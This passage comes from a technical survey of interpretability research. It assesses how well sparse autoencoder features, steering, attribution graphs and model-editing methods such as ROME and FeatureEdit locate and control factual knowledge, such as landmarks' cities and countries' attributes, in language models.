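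The neuron results closely resemble those of these two crude strategies, though the real mix of continents may have been different. The OpenAI SAE did only slightly better. Its mask swapped about 70 percent of the active features to change the country and about 30 percent to change the continent. A score of 73 is therefore probably less of a partial success than it sounds.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, using swaps at the last token of each city's name. The table shows how three of their methods performed on cities they had not used to choose features. The first figure is Cause and the second is Iso, which here covers all five other attributes.

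| Units swapped | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 70 / 40 | 15 / 83 | 5 / 92 |
| DAS, trained only to change the target | 84 / 30 | 86 / 67 | 74 / 36 |
| DAS, also trained to preserve the rest | 66 / 83 | 69 / 92 | 52 / 86 |

Swapping the SAE's language features changed the language in only 5 percent of cases, which is mostly why it left the other attributes almost entirely unchanged. Swapping the country features did change the country, but it usually changed other attributes too. Across all six attributes, the SAE averaged 52.8 and the better version of DAS averaged 73.4.

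These figures may understate what this SAE can do. Huang and colleagues chose its features by the weights of a classifier that predicted each attribute from the activations. As the comparison of correlation scores and gradients showed, such weights poorly predict the effect of an intervention. They had also trained the SAE themselves on a fairly small set of Wikipedia sentences. Chaudhary and Geiger chose features with a mask trained on actual swaps, which is a fairer test.

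### Newer autoencoders

*SAEBench* applied this test to a much larger and more recent collection of over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most of its comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The RAVEL part covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. The researchers kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate.

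They learned a mask from 7,000 examples and tested it on 3,000 more. Half of the training examples rewarded changing the target attribute, and the other half rewarded preserving the other attributes. They left out the reconstruction error at each swap. Adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because the error still contained information about the original entity.

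Results differed clearly by SAE design, with Matryoshka SAEs doing best and the original ReLU design worst. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the vector with a small set of its features, then again with larger sets that include the small one. This encourages it to keep broad features, such as one for a whole country, alongside narrow ones, which should reduce the absorption described earlier.

Scores also improved when more features were active at each token. The best results came with over 400 active features, but researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 because a shorter list is easier to read. *SAEBench* suggests that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the SAEs that are easiest to inspect may be among the worst at separating a city's country from its language.

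Supervised directions combined with a mask reached 0.87 in the same test. They were trained for ten passes through the examples, while the SAE masks were trained for two, so the comparison favours them somewhat. The figure is useful mainly as evidence that a good deal of separation is possible in this model.

A successful swap shows that the chosen features can set the country, but other features may also carry that information. *SAEBench* notes that changing a few key features can be enough to change an answer, even when the concept is spread over many more.

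SAEs also show no clear advantage in benchmarks on other tasks. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with neurons and supervised directions. They concluded that DAS performed best and SAE features were no better than neurons. In one test, they tried to swap the answer Gemma was about to give to grade-school science questions with four choices. Averaged over layers, the swap had the predicted result in 88 percent of cases with DAS, 82 percent with neurons and 70 percent with SAE features. These swaps moved the letter of an answer, such as "B", so they provide little evidence about how the model stores the underlying science. But they suggest that the weak results on GPT-2 small were not limited to an old model or to geography.

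### Why a 96 percent success and a near-failure are compatible

Deng and colleagues could steer Gemma from one country to another almost every time, while the other studies often failed to change one fact about a city using SAEs. The studies used different models, SAEs and interventions, but their results probably differ mainly because they defined success differently.

The China and Nigeria example makes this easy to see. The table scores the same three answers in two ways.

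| Question about China | Answer after the swap | Goal: replace China with Nigeria | Goal: change only the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Abuja | Success | Success |
| Currency | Naira | Success | Failure |
| Language | English | Success | Failure |

If the goal is to replace the country, the result is three out of three. If the goal is to change only the capital, the same features get 100 on Cause and 0 on Iso, for a score of 50. A set of features that identifies Nigeria perfectly would therefore do very well on the first test and no better than chance on the second.

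Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off in the two versions of DAS they tested. When they trained the directions only to change a city's country, the swap succeeded in 84 percent of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 30 percent. Training the directions to preserve the other attributes as well raised that share to 83 percent but lowered the success rate to 66 percent. Directions that are good at changing one attribute often change most of the city's other attributes too.

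This fits the earlier idea of an address that identifies an entity. Replacing China's address with Nigeria's would change all three answers, even if the features contain none of them. The swaps in Gemma are therefore strong evidence that the model uses these features in recall, but weak evidence that any single feature carries a particular fact.

### Does a country determine its continent?

One objection to testing country against continent is that it could penalise an SAE unfairly. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that works out the continent from the country should change both answers together. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent, but not the reverse.

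The supervised directions found by DAS are the best evidence that the model's later layers don't simply derive the continent from the country. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, swapping them changed the country correctly in 94 percent of cases and preserved the continent in 93 percent. In the opposite task, they changed the continent in 94 percent of cases and preserved the country in 99 percent. DAS doesn't alter the model's weights, so if the later layers had been deriving the continent from the country, changing the country should have changed the continent too. Instead, they seem to read the two from different parts of the vector, and an SAE with features along those directions could have matched the result.

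The separation may be less clean than 94 percent implies, because the training and test swaps used the same 40 cities. Forty cities fill only a small part of a 768-dimensional space, so DAS had a lot of freedom to find directions that happened to work for them. Huang and colleagues show that results on familiar entities can be misleading. A simple classifier read the birth years of Nobel laureates from Llama 2 7B's activations with 100 percent accuracy for laureates it had trained on, but only 1 percent for new ones.

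Their results on new cities are more convincing for this reason. DAS still changed the continent in 69 percent of those cases and preserved the other attributes, including the country, in 92 percent. This is well short of the result on GPT-2 small, but much better than DAS could do if continent and country were inseparable. The complaint therefore does not generally excuse the SAEs' performance on this pair of attributes.

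It applies more strongly to other pairs. In Llama 2 7B, none of the five supervised methods could properly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language could be separated from continent. If supervised directions can't separate two facts, the model, rather than the SAE, may be the reason an SAE can't either. Results also depend on the layer. With DAS, the share of other attributes that stayed the same when the country was changed rose from about 50 percent at layer 8 to 80 percent at layer 16, halfway through the model. An SAE score is easiest to interpret next to the score of supervised directions for the same attributes at the same layer.

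### A version for landmarks

RAVEL has no landmarks, but the method is easy to apply to them. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether some features encode location, using the Eiffel Tower as the base and Big Ben as the source. After the researcher swaps those features at the last token of the name, the model should place the Eiffel Tower in London but still give 1889 as its opening year and iron as its material.

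A tower's opening year and material are better checks than its country, because the city doesn't determine them. A tower in London has to be in the United Kingdom, so changing the city to London can reasonably be expected to change the country too. Before running the test, the researcher should decide whether to count that change as expected.

Swapping features between two landmarks in the same city is a useful control. Replacing the Eiffel Tower's location features with the Louvre's should change nothing, since both are in Paris. If the model starts to describe the Eiffel Tower as a museum, the features identify the building.

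It also helps to run two simple baselines. Swapping nothing shows how often the answers match by coincidence, and swapping the whole vector shows whether the test can work at that layer, as in the similar check for deletions. If swapping the whole vector produces "London", swapping only the location features must work nearly as well without changing the answers "1889" and "iron". The landmarks used for this test must be different from those used to choose the features.

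## Amplifying a landmark feature

A swap sets a feature to the value it takes on another prompt. In steering, which the refusal experiments also used, researchers choose the value, usually a very high one, and let the model write freely. The best-known example of steering used a feature for a landmark.

### Adding, clamping and strength

Let d be the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest form of steering adds a fixed amount of it at every token:

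x' = x + α d

Clamping instead holds the feature at a chosen value c. If its current activation is a, then

x' = x + (c − a) d

Suppose an Eiffel Tower feature has activation 4 at "Tower" and 0 at "is". Adding with α = 10 brings the totals to 14 and 10, while clamping to 10 makes both 10. The difference matters in long answers because once the model has started writing about the tower, the feature activates without steering, and adding raises the total further.

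Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues report strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in a large sample of text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses raw values from 100 to 575.

A more comparable measure is the ratio r of the added vector's length to the residual-stream vector's length. Later layers rescale their input to a standard length, so a large addition shrinks the original content. If the two vectors are at right angles, that content keeps 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size, which is 89 percent at r = 0.5, 71 percent at r = 1 and 32 percent at r = 3. At high strengths, the later layers therefore receive little information about the user's question or the sentence so far.

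### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature fired on pictures of the bridge as well as on text about it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. The features with the most similar decoder directions included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco.

Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum at every token, while keeping the reconstruction error, made the model begin to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to reach a nearby grocery store, the model suggested walking across the bridge instead of just walking.

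Anthropic put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of the bird's "striking orange color".

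Anthropic called the intervention "precise" and "surgical", and stressed that it involved no hidden instruction or further training. It changed only one feature, but its effects were much less precise, since the bridge appeared in answers to most questions, whether or not it was relevant.

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether a simpler method could steer the model as well as features do. For each of seven features, they built a direction from the difference between average activations on a few examples with the concept and a few without it. This direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases and didn't steer the model usefully in the other five. But they had chosen the seven features for having steered successfully, and had tuned the steering strengths by hand, so the comparison favours the features.

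### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

A later replication tried to produce the same behaviour with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of an open model from Meta. It used feature 21576 from an SAE at layer 15, about halfway through the model. The examples that activate this feature most strongly clearly refer to the tower, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

The experimenters first added the feature's direction at a range of strengths. The answers didn't mention the tower at low strengths, and at high strengths the model wrote nonsense such as "E E E E E", apparently stuck on the first piece of "Eiffel". The best results came in a narrow range in between, at about half the typical length of a residual-stream vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum.

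The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

These strengths are far below the ten times maximum that worked in Claude. Vectors at layer 15 of Llama are about 15 units long, so ten times 4.77 would be more than three times the vector's length. The difference may be because the bridge feature's maximum was much smaller relative to the length of Claude's vectors. If it was 5 percent of their length, ten times the maximum would be half their length, the same proportion that worked in Llama.

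To score the results, the experimenters had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. On 400 prompts, adding the feature at its best strength gave average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and an average score of 0.44. Instructing the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer gave an average score of 1.67. An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56 percent of the steered answers got a zero on at least one rating.

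Clamping made the tower appear more often than adding did, without reducing the other two ratings. The experimenters suggest that clamping may counteract later features that suppress the topic, but they didn't test this. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty for repeated words also made the answers more fluent.

Steering several features at once helped less than expected. The experimenters found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers and searched for the best steering strengths for two of them, then for eight. Both combinations were only marginally better than one feature, though the tower appeared slightly less often. The features may be largely redundant, or the search may have missed the best strengths because the scores were noisy. Even the best version did worse than the plain instruction.

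### AxBench and the choice of features

The replication took its scoring method from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods. *AxBench* used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues steered the model while it answered general instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and scored the answers to the other half. Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive.

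AxBench used the automatic labels of SAE features as its concepts. A low score can therefore mean that the feature steers badly, or that it steers towards something other than its label. Because such labels are often wrong, the second explanation probably accounts for part of the result.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the main problem is choosing features by the text that activates them. They distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which promote particular words. To find output features, they take the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most and strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then calculate

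P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. The feature's output score is the value of P with steering minus its value without.

One feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features had both high input scores and high output scores.

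Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their scores with those from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
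| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered scores with those of Wu and colleagues. Their own unfiltered scores were already higher than Wu and colleagues' scores, possibly because they used different instructions. Filtering raised those unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, while the averages for the other methods include them. The reply shows that the choice of feature matters a lot, but not that SAEs match trained methods on any given concept.

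Later work supports the point about selection. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, then filtered them by output score and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting is an unfair baseline, because the model was trained to follow instructions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it, and that related features with lower correlations could be about as effective.

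This debate is about controlling a model's output, so its results don't carry over directly to factual recall. An Eiffel Tower feature can help the model recall Paris without promoting the word "Paris", so it would have a low output score. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers, where much of this information should be available, tend to have low input and output scores. If steering with a feature works poorly, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature has no role in recall.

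### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether Anthropic's results held for other features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

They first reproduced the basic finding. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. With negative steering, the model no longer mentioned coffee when asked which part of the Swedish breakfast grows mainly in Brazil.

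Steering showed that two features had wrong labels, which was not apparent from their strongest examples. A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered it negatively on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so it evidently still represented the object and had lost only the word. A feature labelled as being about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected words containing "mor" in general.

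Features with similar labels were hard to tell apart. Layer 18 had five features for coffee, with labels that mentioned drinks, experiences, cafés or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to them, with the responses put on a common scale. For only two of the five lists did the intended feature respond most strongly. The lists are short, and the scaling affects the ranking, but the labels would have been little help in choosing among these features.

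Small changes in strength also had odd effects. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model mention coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and its grammar began to break down at 8. Amplifying a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every reported strength.

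Some of this could be chance, because Ronge and colleagues sampled words at random with a fixed seed, and a slight change in the probabilities can then select a different sport. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would show whether the tennis feature really favours soccer at low strength. They present their findings as examples, not estimates of how often steering fails.

Steering worked best in the middle layers of the network, while steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering late ones had little influence. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a related pattern in a 9-billion-parameter model, where 2.7 percent of features at layer 20 failed to respond at any strength tested, compared with 46 percent at layer 36. A landmark feature that has no effect when amplified may therefore just need more strength than the researcher tried.

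### Mentioning a landmark is not recalling a fact

Successful steering shows that adding a feature's direction pushes the output towards a topic. If the feature's label predicted that topic, the result is good evidence for the label. It is better evidence than a list of top-activating examples because steering tests the feature's effect.

Amplifying a feature doesn't show that the model uses its direction to recall a fact. Steering usually sets the feature to values outside its normal range, and the refusal experiments showed that an effect can be much weaker at ordinary values. A direction can also influence the output without being used in normal processing. For example, adding a large multiple of the vector the model uses to score "Paris" would make it write "Paris" more often, even if no layer used that direction to recall where the Eiffel Tower is.

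Facts in a steered answer don't have to come from the amplified feature. Golden Gate Claude could output the fact that the bridge charges a toll even if the bridge feature didn't contain it. Steering only had to make the model write "Golden Gate Bridge". The name then became part of the model's input, and the model could recall facts about the bridge in the usual way.

The benchmark scores don't help with this because none of the three ratings measures factual accuracy. A fluent answer that placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon could receive full marks for including the concept.

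### Asking factual questions under moderate steering

A better test is to clamp the feature while prompting for a fact about the landmark without naming it, as in "The landmark on the postcard is in the city of". The researcher clamps the feature only at "postcard", to a value it normally takes at the end of the tower's name (no higher than 4.77 for the Llama feature). The researcher then measures the probability of "Paris" as the next token, before the model can write "Eiffel".

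The same clamp should then be applied to questions about the landmark's opening year and material:

- If the model answers "Paris", "1889" and "iron", the feature is enough to identify the tower.
- If only the city changes, the feature more likely carries location.
- If "Paris" becomes more likely on every question, including the one about the year, the feature promotes the word or the topic.

A sentence in which the postcard shows the Colosseum is a useful control. If clamping the feature at "postcard" makes "Paris" almost as likely there, even though the sentence goes on to name the Colosseum, the feature probably just pushes the model towards Paris in general. The matched features used as controls for deletion can also be used here, as can random directions of the same length. Repeating the test at several strengths also helps, because an effect that appears only at two or three times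 the feature's natural maximum is weak evidence about ordinary recall.

Yona and colleagues used a similar design in their placeholder experiment, but they intervened on MLP neurons and tuned the strength for each entity. The country swaps in Gemma also changed factual answers, but they involved whole groups of features across many layers.

If clamping the feature alone didn't produce "Paris", the result would be hard to interpret without the whole-vector check used for deletions and swaps. If copying the whole vector from "Tower" to "postcard" does produce "Paris", the output also depends on something else in the vector.

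Success would show that the feature can trigger recall at a strength the model itself produces. Deleting the feature when the prompt does name the tower would test whether the model depends on it, but neither test shows where the weights store the fact.

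## Tracing a feature back to the weights

A Paris feature at layer 12 may only reflect information that earlier layers added, so finding it there doesn't show that layer 12's weights store the fact. To trace the feature back to the weights, a researcher has to identify which components make it fire and which later components use it, then change those components' weights and check whether the model's answers about the fact change.

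To trace a feature back to the weights, a researcher has to find which components make it fire and which later components use it. The researcher then changes those components' weights and checks whether the model's answer about the fact changes.

### Which components make the feature fire

Because the residual stream is a sum, the number that decides whether a feature fires is also a sum. If e is the feature's encoder direction and b its bias, the pre-activation (the value before the function σ) is

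e · x + b = e · x_start + Σ (e · attention_i) + Σ (e · MLP_i) + b

where x_start is the token's initial vector and attention_i and MLP_i are what layer i adds. If the SAE rescales its input, the same scaling applies to every term. Each attention term can be split further by head and by the token the head attended to, and each MLP term by neuron.

The table gives invented figures for a Paris feature at layer 12, read at "Tower" in two names.

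| Contribution to the pre-activation | Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vector for "Tower" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attention, layers 0–5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| MLPs, layers 0–5 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Attention, layers 6–12 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| MLPs, layers 6–12 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 12.0 | −0.2 |

The second name is needed because part of each contribution would be the same for any tower. The early MLPs account for 6.6 of the 12.2 difference between the totals, or 54 percent, so they are the first place to look for the link between the tower and Paris.

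A large contribution shows where the feature's direction entered the stream, which may not be where the model first retrieved the information. An MLP in layer 3 could write the tower's location in a direction that this encoder ignores, and an MLP in layer 9 could then convert it into the feature's direction. Researchers therefore have to repeat the calculation for the inputs of the neurons that contribute most, until the remaining inputs identify the tower but not its location.

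The next step is to change the weights. To locate a fact, a researcher can stop one MLP at a time from writing along e, much as Ferrando and colleagues did for all the matrices at once in their refusal experiment. If e has length 1 and W is the MLP's output matrix, the altered matrix is

W' = W − e eᵀ W

and nothing this MLP writes can then contribute to the feature. If altering layer 3 makes the model forget which landmarks are in Paris, while altering layers 4 to 12 has little effect, layer 3 is a good candidate. This edit would affect every Paris landmark, so a claim about the Eiffel Tower alone needs a narrower change, such as altering only the neurons that respond to its name.

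### Which components use it

The feature's effect on later layers depends on how its decoder direction d lines up with their weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, from January 2026, builds a method on comparisons like this, which need no text. It uses four projections. Two of them compare the feature with input and output tokens, as described earlier. The other two apply to each attention head in the next layer:

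q = norm(d) · W_Q

k = norm(d) · W_K

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before attention. The vector q describes how the feature changes what its own position attends to, and k describes the feature's effect on how much later positions attend to that position. For a landmark feature, k matters more, because the end of the prompt has to attend to "Tower" to retrieve the city.

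The study calls a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By this standard, 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B are semantic. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, ranging from 10 to 50 percent in the smaller model. The pattern across layers depends less on them. In Gemma, the share is high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it starts near zero and passes 50 percent at the last layer.

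Attention scores show roughly the opposite pattern in Gemma, where they are strongest in the middle layers. In the study, a query specialist is a feature that gives over 95 percent of its estimated attention to just ten other features in at least one head. These make up 54 percent of features in Gemma 2 9B but only 10 percent in Llama. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than a quarter of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Key hubs are rarer, at 6 percent of features in Gemma 2 9B and under 1 percent in Llama. The estimates are calculated as if all the SAE's features competed for attention at once, although only a small fraction are active in any real text.

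The researchers tested these predictions by deleting up to 100 features per layer and comparing each with a control that fired at the same token. Deleting a semantic feature changed the score of the token it promoted most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the controls. Deleting a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting its control. For key hubs the ratio was 9 to 37, but the typical change in incoming attention was never above 0.003.

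The ratios are probably too large. The researchers chose controls with decoder directions of similar length but did not match their activations, and they ran each test on the prompt that activates the chosen feature most strongly. Removing a control that was barely active on that prompt would have changed little. The projections do seem to predict real effects, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

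The four projections leave out the MLPs and the matrices that determine what an attention head copies, which are the parts most likely to produce "Paris". A fifth projection, d W_V W_O, would help with the attention heads. W_V and W_O are a head's value and output matrices, and the product approximates what the head writes when it attends to a token where the feature is active. If that vector promotes "Paris" for a feature that only identifies the Eiffel Tower, the head's weights supply the city, so the fact is stored after the SAE's layer. Geva and colleagues found some heads that work this way.

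### Why transcoders bear more directly on storage

A residual-stream SAE describes only what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so the encoder directions describe what the MLP responds to and the decoder directions what the MLP adds to the residual stream. If a transcoder feature fires on the Eiffel Tower and writes a direction for Paris that was missing from the MLP's input, that is fairly direct evidence that this MLP's weights link the two, which a residual-stream feature cannot provide by itself.

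Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(m ≤ ℓ) W_dec,(m→ℓ) a_m

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The matrix W_dec,(m→ℓ) holds what features at layer m write to layer ℓ. The advantage of a cross-layer transcoder, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), is that it can represent a feature once, while separate transcoders for each layer tend to learn a new copy at every layer.

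The compactness of a cross-layer transcoder makes it harder to locate a fact. Suppose one of its features detects the Eiffel Tower at layer 3 and contributes "Paris" to the MLP output at layer 9. In the language model, layer 9's MLP adds "Paris" using its own weights, but the transcoder shows a single feature that starts at layer 3. Transcoders trained on one layer at a time give a longer and more repetitive account, but they show more clearly which MLP does what.

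### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly active features. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up all the direct routes from the decoder directions of s to the encoder direction of t. These strengths add up to t's pre-activation, much as the contributions in the earlier table did. To make the sum exact, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the attention patterns at the values they had on this prompt and added error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

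The full graphs are too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues report that their pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped related features by hand. In the simplified Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The model also seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

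They tested the graph by holding each group of features at a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed larger values.

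The Dallas graph goes further than the experiment on Kobe Bryant and Sacramento, where deleting SAE features showed that the intermediate facts mattered but did not show what produced them. The graph separates two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and suggests that the model retrieves the second partly by using the first.

The graph is weaker evidence about where either fact is stored, because it describes a model in which transcoder features replace Claude's MLPs, and the replacement may reach the same answer in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the remaining prompts were fairly hard.

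The interventions provide only partial confirmation. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations of earlier layers fixed during a test, so some of the effects on other features will necessarily agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence. Even the answer "Sacramento" is ambiguous, because the California features write to many later layers and may promote the name directly. Repeating the swap with a prompt that asks for the state's largest city would help show whether these features supply the state or its capital.

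The graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to those tokens. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, adds a method for tracing the attention scores. According to the post, this method confirmed some hypotheses from the 2025 study that the original graphs couldn't test, though many questions about attention remain open. For a landmark, the attention scores could determine whether the model retrieves the city from "Tower" at all.

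### Causal tracing and the limits of editing

Researchers looked for stored facts in the model's own components before SAEs became common. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens so that the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring the activations of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had a strong effect, and they concluded that these MLPs store factual associations.

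They supported this conclusion with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changed one MLP so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If k is the vector of neuron activations that the tower produces in that MLP, and v is an output that leads to "Rome", a simple version of the edit is

W' = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)

The new matrix W' maps k to v and gives the same output as the original matrix for any input orthogonal to k. ROME adds a correction to reduce the edit's effect on other common inputs.

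This formula works whatever W contained before, even if every entry was zero. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP can override a fact, which it might do even if the model had stored the fact elsewhere.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. This is a serious objection to using ROME's success as evidence for storage, but a weaker one to tracing itself, since tracing could correctly identify where the model normally retrieves a fact even if an edit in another layer overrides the result.

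Later work suggests that edits are less like precise changes to a stored record. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which edits failed or damaged a model's general abilities, and others suggesting that different wordings of one fact can rely on different neurons. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment on synthetic data in which editing one fact distorted the model's representations of entities well beyond that fact.

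Erasing a fact is better evidence of storage than overwriting it. If particular weights store the Eiffel Tower's location, removing them should leave the model unable to give the location, however the question is worded, but still able to recall other facts.

### Erasing facts with FeatureEdit

Chen and colleagues, who deleted SAE features in Gemma 2 as discussed above, also tried to erase facts from the weights. They invented 1,500 private facts, such as a named person's social security number, and wrote six questions for each. They first trained the models on these facts, so they knew the information was there to remove.

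The FeatureEdit method selects features associated with a fact and passes each one back through the SAE by itself. This gives a value for how strongly the feature is tied to each MLP neuron. Where the value exceeds 0.1, FeatureEdit sets the corresponding weights in the MLP's output matrix to zero. The alternative method removes the whole output of neurons associated with the fact. The table gives the approximate results.

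| Measure after editing | FeatureEdit | Neuron-based editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on questions about the private facts | 80% | 65% |
| Fails on the same questions reworded | 70% | 25% |
| Correct on unrelated questions | 70% | 20% |
| Relative change in perplexity | 10% | 30% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so smaller changes are better. The second row is the most relevant to storage. Neuron-based editing often made the model fail on one wording but still recall the fact with others, so it had not removed the fact in those cases. FeatureEdit's effect carried over to most rewordings.

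The neuron results are hard to interpret, though. After the neuron edit, the model still answered about 75 percent of the reworded questions about private facts but only 20 percent of the unrelated questions. It would be odd for an edit to damage unrelated facts more than the ones it targets. The unrelated questions may have been difficult to begin with, but Chen and colleagues don't report the unedited model's accuracy on them. Without that figure, it is also unclear how much of FeatureEdit's 30 percent failure rate on those questions is a side effect.

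The description of the method also has gaps. Chen and colleagues write that they used features of the residual stream after the MLP, but their formula requires a vector with one entry per MLP neuron, and a residual stream vector has far fewer. They use the feature's index to pick a row of the output matrix, although there are many more features than rows. They call the mapping from features to weights "suboptimal" and expect it to need a better algorithm.

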